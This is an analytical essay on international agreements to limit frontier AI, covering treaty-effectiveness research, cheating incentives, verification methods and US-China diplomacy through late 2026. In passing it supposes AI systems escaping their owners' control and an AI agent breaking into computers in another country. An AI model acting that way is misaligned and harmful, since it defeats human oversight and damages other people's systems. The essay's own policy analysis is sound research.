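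The threat of exclusion works only on a country that would lose more from it than the other members would. The postal union also shows that a great power can win concessions by threatening to leave. The union sets the rates that postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave, complaining that the rates favoured Chinese sellers. Eleven months later the other members agreed to let it set its own rates, and it stayed.

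### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to settle part of this argument with statistics in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Eighty-two of these gave enough detail to combine in a single analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

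*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect on average. In these five groups, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no clear difference. This supports Downs and colleagues against Chayes and Chayes, who put much of their faith in transparency.

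Two other results fit the Chayes view better. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. Studies that measured a treaty's effects soon after signing also found larger effects than studies that measured them later. He suggests that the negotiations themselves, and the attention they attract, may change behaviour more than the law that follows.

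The review's evidence on great powers is weak. It left out treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty and New START. It defined enforcement as a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, so the direct retaliation that arms control relies on would not qualify. States also choose which treaties carry penalties, and they may add them where they already intend to comply. However, the researchers planned to compare treaties by enforcement before they saw the results, according to the published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not simply pick out a pattern afterwards.

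Another weakness is that, to combine the studies, they converted each result to a z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect in a large study can score as high as a big effect in a small one. The review is therefore better evidence about whether treaties had effects than about how large those effects were. Poirier and Hoffman call for better studies, but also conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

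### When cheating pays

An invented example shows how detection, punishment and beliefs about AI interact. Suppose a treaty is worth 3 points a year to each of two countries. A country that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, then 1 point a year after that, because its partner finds out and stops cooperating for good.

Whether a government gains more by cheating than by complying depends on the discount factor *d*, the weight it gives to next year's points compared with this year's. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means when *d* is at least 0.5.

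Most governments care about next year more than that, so the treaty should hold if detection is quick, but slow detection weakens it. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat if it expected to collect the 5 points for seven years before anyone noticed, because 0.9⁷ is only about 0.48.

This assumes that the partner can always punish a cheat later, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might be too strong to punish. In a simple example, cheating brings a decisive gain of 100 if the country wins before anyone detects it, which happens with probability *q*. The country loses 40 if the others detect it first, and continued compliance is worth zero. Cheating then has a higher expected value than complying if 100*q* − 40(1 − *q*) is more than zero, so *q* must be above 40/140, or about 0.29.

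Heavier penalties are of limited help. If a cheat's chance of winning undetected rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 100 to 900. Judging by the sanctions on Russia, other countries would probably struggle to impose and maintain such a severe penalty.

Faster detection lowers *q* directly. Suppose that a secret project takes twelve months and that inspectors are equally likely to discover it at any time while it runs. To keep *q* below 0.29, they would have to find such projects within 9.6 months on average. If better algorithms cut the project to three months, they would have to find it within 2.4 months on average. An inspectorate that was fast enough when the treaty began could therefore become too slow as algorithms improve.

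Winning might also be dangerous. Suppose the winner has a chance *r* of losing control of its system or suffering some other catastrophe, with a payoff of −500. Winning is then worth 100(1 − *r*) − 500*r*, or 100 − 600*r*.

| Chance that winning ends in catastrophe | Value of winning | Chance of winning undetected above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 29% |
| 5% | 70 | 36% |
| 10% | 40 | 50% |
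| 15% | 10 | 80% |
| 1 in 6, or more | 0 or less | Cheating never pays |

When the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, inspectors can take much longer to find a twelve-month project, about 17 months on average, and still deter it. When the risk is 1 in 6, nobody would want to win even without a penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and point out that these rest on different assumptions, so a leader who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others.

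Both countries have to share the belief, however. If American leaders put the risk at 20 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at zero, the United States has no reason to cheat, but China does whenever its chance of winning undetected is above 29 per cent. Inspectors would have to be good enough to deter the less worried country.

Each government also has to believe that the other is worried. Suppose one of them sees no danger in winning but thinks that, if it complies, its rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning in secret, in which case it would lose 100. Complying would then be worth −30 to it instead of zero. If cheating first could remove that threat, cheating would be the better choice at any chance of success above about 7 per cent. Inspections that reassured it about its rival would raise that threshold back to 29 per cent.

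## Whether the United States and China would accept a binding body

Inspections can reassure a government only if its rival lets the inspectors in. Before agreeing, Washington and Beijing would each want to know that inspectors could detect violations without taking military plans or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Engineers can partly answer that question, but whether either government wants a limit at all is a political matter. The best guide to that is what the two governments have signed, joined and refused since 2024.

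### What each side would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the declared work on AI chips happen as the owner described it?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the chips in known data centres also do something their owner left out?
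- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

A cheat has to beat only one of these checks, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They find that most methods need years of research, but that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. This makes consent harder to secure, because the methods that are ready now are mostly intrusive, and those that would best protect secrets are unfinished. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described international proposals as dependent on mechanisms that do not yet exist at "governance grade".

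| Method | What it can show | Readiness | How cheaper or dispersed training weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who owns each AI chip and where it is | Could start now for new chips; older ones need tracing | Fewer missing chips are enough for a violation |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they are off | Could start now, if the host agrees | Inspectors have more and smaller sites to visit |
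| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Already works for sites above about 10 megawatts | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Security features inside chips | What code and data a chip used | Early versions exist, but experts could probably hack them | Older and consumer chips lack them |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Mostly designs; the strongest need new hardware | They miss any computer without a tap |
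| Power and heat sensors | Whether chips did more work than the owner declared | Analysts have not solved how to interpret the readings | A smaller run can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Could start now; reliability unknown | Automated research needs fewer people |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and plans | Already operating | Small projects leave fewer traces |

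### Counting chips and finding the rest

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored building. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

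Companies have already bought about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may still be unaccounted for. Ten thousand H100s, 1 per cent of that number, could exceed the MIRI agreement's training limit in a little over a day.

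Inspectors would therefore also have to search for hidden sites. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with the power of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one.

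That test covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A state might even hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether sensors could find such a site by its heat, sound or appearance, a question it says had not been seriously investigated before. But few companies have built underwater data centres, and Baker and colleagues note that hiring one would create more potential whistleblowers.

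The search gets harder each year. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited in the MIRI agreement, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. Within a year, it would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, so a violator could avoid building a large site at all. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

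Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given level of AI ability indefinitely. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a pause during which computing power keeps growing. In one example, both countries gain enough from cooperating to justify the monitoring, but only for the first 18.9 months.

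### Looking inside without taking the secrets

Counting the chips in a building does not show what they are doing, and the most precise evidence of that would come from the chips themselves. A security feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's data, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Many flaws in a chip's circuits cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost around $120 billion.

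China would also have little reason to trust an American chip that reports on its owner. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding this problem by putting a device on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world.

1. The device computes a hash of all data going in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
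2. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner can read the same signal, to confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to send the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and tells the inspectors whether it matches.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would stop a company from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would not stop the work itself, and someone would have to guard the building against hidden connections. Repeating AI computations exactly is also an unsolved problem.

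Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only very slow connections between groups. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but they could not efficiently train a large model across the groups.

Switching chips off would protect secrets best, since an idle chip contains none. A ban on large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows them after a safety test, which would require inspectors to examine a rival's best model. But owners would lose whatever permitted work the chips could have done.

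Declaring where data centres are also tells a rival where to strike, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites showed. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Both could retaliate if attacked, as the United States and China can today, so the Soviet precedent fits the United States and China better than Iran's experience does.

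### People and small experiments

Governments could start gathering evidence from AI developers' staff almost immediately. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and builders and technicians may also have useful information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, following the example of an American financial regulator that has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A government could still run a secret project with a few loyal people under surveillance, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

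Limits on research are the hardest to check. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI agreement would let people keep the equivalent of sixteen H100s undeclared. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which were useful.

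Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify research limits, including search warrants, sting operations and AI systems that review code. Some are not ready, and he warns that others may be undesirable. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, but calls this speculative.

American and Chinese inspectors could probably monitor each other's large, declared data centres well enough to support a first agreement, if both governments gave them generous access. They could not yet rule out a determined secret project with a few thousand chips. The technical obstacles are serious, but they do not explain why the two governments have not tried even the methods that work now.

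### Seven steps and no binding limit

The diplomatic record has grown quickly, but none of the seven steps below obliges the United States or China to limit frontier AI.

| Step | Status | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | General Assembly created both; their conclusions do not bind states | Voted against the panel's membership | Supports both |
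| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2025 | Chinese proposal | Has not backed it | Proposed it |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September 2026 | Political statement | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | No legal effect | Permanent member | Permanent member |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political agreement; dialogue begun, channel still in preparation in November | Joined | Joined |
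| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Political commitments | Did not sign, though American companies did | Did not sign |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Pledge of more cooperation, in China's account | Took part | Took part |

The UN's panel has forty experts who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI each year. They may not prescribe policies, and their mandate excludes military uses. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can order an inspection, but both could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, and a treaty would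 depend on shared fear of that danger.

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, where China wants to base it. The proposal focuses on shared technology, common standards and help for developing countries. China did not offer to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. At the end of 2025 the organisation was still only a plan, and the Paris text of November 2026 does not list the organisation among the efforts it builds on.

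### The call of 21 September

Finland and Norway came closest to asking for a body that could check the great powers. In their statement, they invite UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They also ask companies to accept mandatory tests before release. They do not say who would run the institution, whether anyone would have a veto, or what would happen to a state that refused inspection.

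News reports differ on the number of signatories. The official list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names from 20 countries. The list has more names than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Her signature does not commit each EU member, and France did not sign. The statement remained open to other leaders, so later counts may be higher.

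None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed. The signatories still have some leverage, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and the United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in data centres. They could set up an institution among themselves, but its inspectors would have no right to enter an American or Chinese laboratory.

Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council. The United States and China could each veto any binding response. The Paris text refers to the session only as a meeting.

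### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have done more with each other than with anyone else. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would write a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

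Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, negotiators again discussed AI alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The visit produced what the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry confirming the talks and a channel for AI incidents.

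Accounts differ slightly on whether the two countries agreed on a name for the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Negotiators who have not settled on a name for the technology will need longer to define which versions of it to forbid.

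The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

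In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

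### Paris and Shenzhen

The French president's office published the Paris text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it, with the list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Leaders of nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

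Five of the nine countries had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so 24 countries appear on at least one of the two lists. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members of the UN Security Council among them.

Signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and protect whistleblowers. The developers also committed to being able to shut down their models, including during training. These promises are more specific than those of September, but national authorities would oversee them. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help them cooperate on incidents. The declaration does not mention a limit on training or an international inspectorate.

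Ten days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to write an action plan for relations in general and that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account at the time, and neither side announced a major breakthrough.

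The United States issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a consultant explains that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. That assurance is a weak basis for a limit on AI, which would have to remain in force after both men leave office. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

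### First steps or substitutes

Optimists can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the partial test ban that August and agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. Rivals often begin with steps that require little of them, and the AI dialogue between the United States and China was only months old in late 2026. An exchange of testing methods could also give the two countries a shared way to recognise a dangerous model.

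The history of the United States and China is less encouraging. Their defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The link has not led to any limit on either country's weapons.

The topics of the AI talks also fit the view that the talks are a substitute for binding rules. Both governments benefit from keeping models from terrorists and warning of accidents, and neither has to restrain its own programme to do so. The Security Council's Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction worked in much the same way. A government can also use a dialogue to show worried voters that it is acting, or to justify ignoring the institution that Finland and Norway want. In the week of the September announcement, Trump told the UN that he rejected global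 control of AI.

A halt would also benefit the two countries differently. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the country behind advances partly by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as it catches up. A leader that pauses would therefore stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This might make a halt easier for Washington to accept, but Beijing could see the halt as a way to preserve American superiority.

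So far the record fits the substitute reading slightly better, because neither government has accepted anything that would slow its best laboratory. But both readings predict cheap agreements at this stage, so more summits and declarations would tell us little. Costlier steps would tell us more:

- An incident channel that works would be modest evidence. The telling case would be a government that promptly reported an embarrassing failure by its own company, which the other might not have discovered.
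- Laws that force American and Chinese developers to report such failures would be somewhat stronger, since companies and security agencies would resist them.
- Reciprocal inspections would be much stronger, even at one data centre in each country. They would show that both governments were willing to risk some secrets for reassurance.
- A ratified limit would largely settle the matter, provided that it was below what the leading developers already planned to do. In the United States a formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

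The substitute reading would gain support if the talks continued for several years without a trial inspection, especially after a serious AI accident. It would gain more if engineers demonstrated a device that protected both sides' secrets and the two governments still refused to test it, because they could no longer blame the technology.
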